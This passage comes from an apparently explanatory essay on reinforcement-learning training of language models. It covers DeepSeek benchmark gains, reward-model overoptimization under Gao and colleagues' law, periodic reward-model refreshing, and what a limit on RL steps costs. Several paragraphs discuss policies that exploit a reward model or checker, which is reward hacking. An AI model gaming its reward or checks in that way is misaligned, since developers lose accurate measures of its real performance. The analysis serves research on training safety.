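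The model still improved a lot on chat benchmarks during the final stage.

| Benchmark | Before the final RL stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 75.6% | 92.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| C-SimpleQA (factual questions in Chinese) | 66.9% | 63.7% |

These scores cover all 1,700 steps, so they don't show what the last 400 contributed or whether 200 or 800 would have been better. Using Arena-Hard to decide when to stop would also have been risky. DeepSeek-AI created the training pairs for its helpfulness reward model by having another language model compare answers in Arena-Hard's prompt format. The benchmark also uses a language model as its judge, so it may reward the same flaws as the reward model. Codeforces problems have objectively correct answers, so scores on them could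 reveal damage, but only to programming ability.

The 400-step limit is part of one model's recipe, and DeepSeek-AI does not present it as a safety commitment for future models. Such a commitment would need to fix the size of a step as well as the number of steps, because a developer could otherwise stay within the limit while raising the learning rate. A temporary pause in training gives the developer time to repair the reward or strengthen safeguards, but it doesn't limit the total optimization pressure. If the run resumes from the same checkpoint, the policy is as far from its starting point as before, and training can push it further.

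### Refreshing the reward model

A developer who wants to continue RL after the reward model becomes unreliable can replace it. Annotators compare responses from the current policy, the developer trains a new reward model on those comparisons, and RL continues against the new model. Its training data covers the kind of responses that the policy now produces, including some that exploited the old model.

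Gao and colleagues used their RL law to predict how much this would help. A single run that covers a distance d has a gold gain of

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Now divide the same distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model. One round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)). Adding up k rounds gives

d(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

so the extra gain is βd ln k. With the invented coefficients used earlier (α = 0.7, β = 0.25), a single run peaks at d = 6.05 with a gain of 1.51. Covering the same distance in two rounds would raise the gain to 2.56, and four rounds would raise it to 3.61. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, about 1.05.

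The α term doesn't change. Gao and colleagues associate it with regressional Goodhart, where the policy selects for noise in the reward. In this analysis, refreshing the reward model reduces the harm from unfamiliar responses but not the loss from ordinary noise.

The derivation assumes that distances add up across rounds, which is plausible if the policy keeps moving in the same direction. In the earlier example, where the probability of "yes" rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in four stages, the square roots of the four KL values add up to 0.64, close to the square root of the KL for the whole change, 0.61. If each round moved in an unrelated direction, the KL values would add instead, and four equal rounds would move the policy only twice as far as one round.

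The other assumption is that α and β stay the same in every round. That requires each new reward model to be as good as the first, even though the policy's responses may have become harder to judge. It also requires enough new data. If 20,000 comparisons are split across ten rounds, each round gets 2,000, and reward models in the 2022 experiment did little better than chance with fewer than about that many. Training on old and new comparisons together would help, but the older ones cover responses that the policy may no longer write.

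The formula can't hold for very large k, because it predicts unlimited gain over a fixed distance. If gold rewards have Gaussian-like tails with σ = 1, the σ√(2K) ceiling in this example is 8.6, which the formula exceeds after about 105 rounds. It probably fails much sooner, because the RL law is unreliable at the short distances that each round would cover. Gao and colleagues left tests of both assumptions to future work. The reference resets that Ackermann and colleagues studied don't test them, because a reset changes the model from which the penalty measures drift but not the reward model.

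### What a step limit costs

If gold reward peaks during training, stopping at the peak loses no performance. With an accurate checker, performance may keep improving as long as training continues, in which case any limit on RL steps leaves the model less capable than it could have been.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* offers a way to estimate that loss. It fits the pass rate on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute:

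share of the total possible gain = 1 / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

Here C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The pass rate grows slowly, then quickly, and then levels off.

The next table shows how much of a run's final gain the model would have after half or a tenth of the compute. The values of B and the run lengths are invented.

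| Compute used by the full run | B | Share of final gain at half the compute | Share at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| C_mid | 1 | 67% | 18% |
| C_mid | 2 | 40% | 2% |
| 4 × C_mid | 1 | 83% | 36% |
| 4 × C_mid | 2 | 85% | 15% |
| 20 × C_mid | 1 | 95% | 70% |
| 20 × C_mid | 2 | 99% | 80% |

Halving a run can therefore reduce its gain by 1% or by 60%, depending mainly on whether the curve has leveled off. A developer can fit the curve partway through training and estimate how much gain would be lost by setting a limit. The fit needs a reasonable amount of data, and the paper generally excludes the first 1,500 or so GPU hours of each run.

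The curve plots pass rate against compute instead of steps, and compute and steps can differ considerably. If responses grow longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, later steps use more compute, so stopping after half the steps saves more than half the compute. If the policy is learning to exploit the checker, some of the gain in pass rate apparently lost to a limit is not real improvement.

An average pass rate can also hide which abilities a limit on RL steps would affect. *DeepSeek-R1* breaks down R1-Zero's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark that groups problems into five levels of difficulty. On the three easiest levels, accuracy quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. Over the run, it rose from about 78% to 95% on the fourth level and from about 55% to 90% on the hardest. A short run would have captured most of the gain on easy problems but a smaller share of the gain on hard ones.

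Some of R1-Zero's habits also appeared late. Early in training, the model hardly used the word "wait" to interrupt and reconsider its reasoning. It did so occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and much more often after step 8,000. A limit of 4,000 steps, 38% of the run, would have ended training before this habit became common. A policy's behavior early in a run therefore may not reveal which habits, useful or harmful, longer training would add. The timing doesn't prove that this particular habit improved accuracy.
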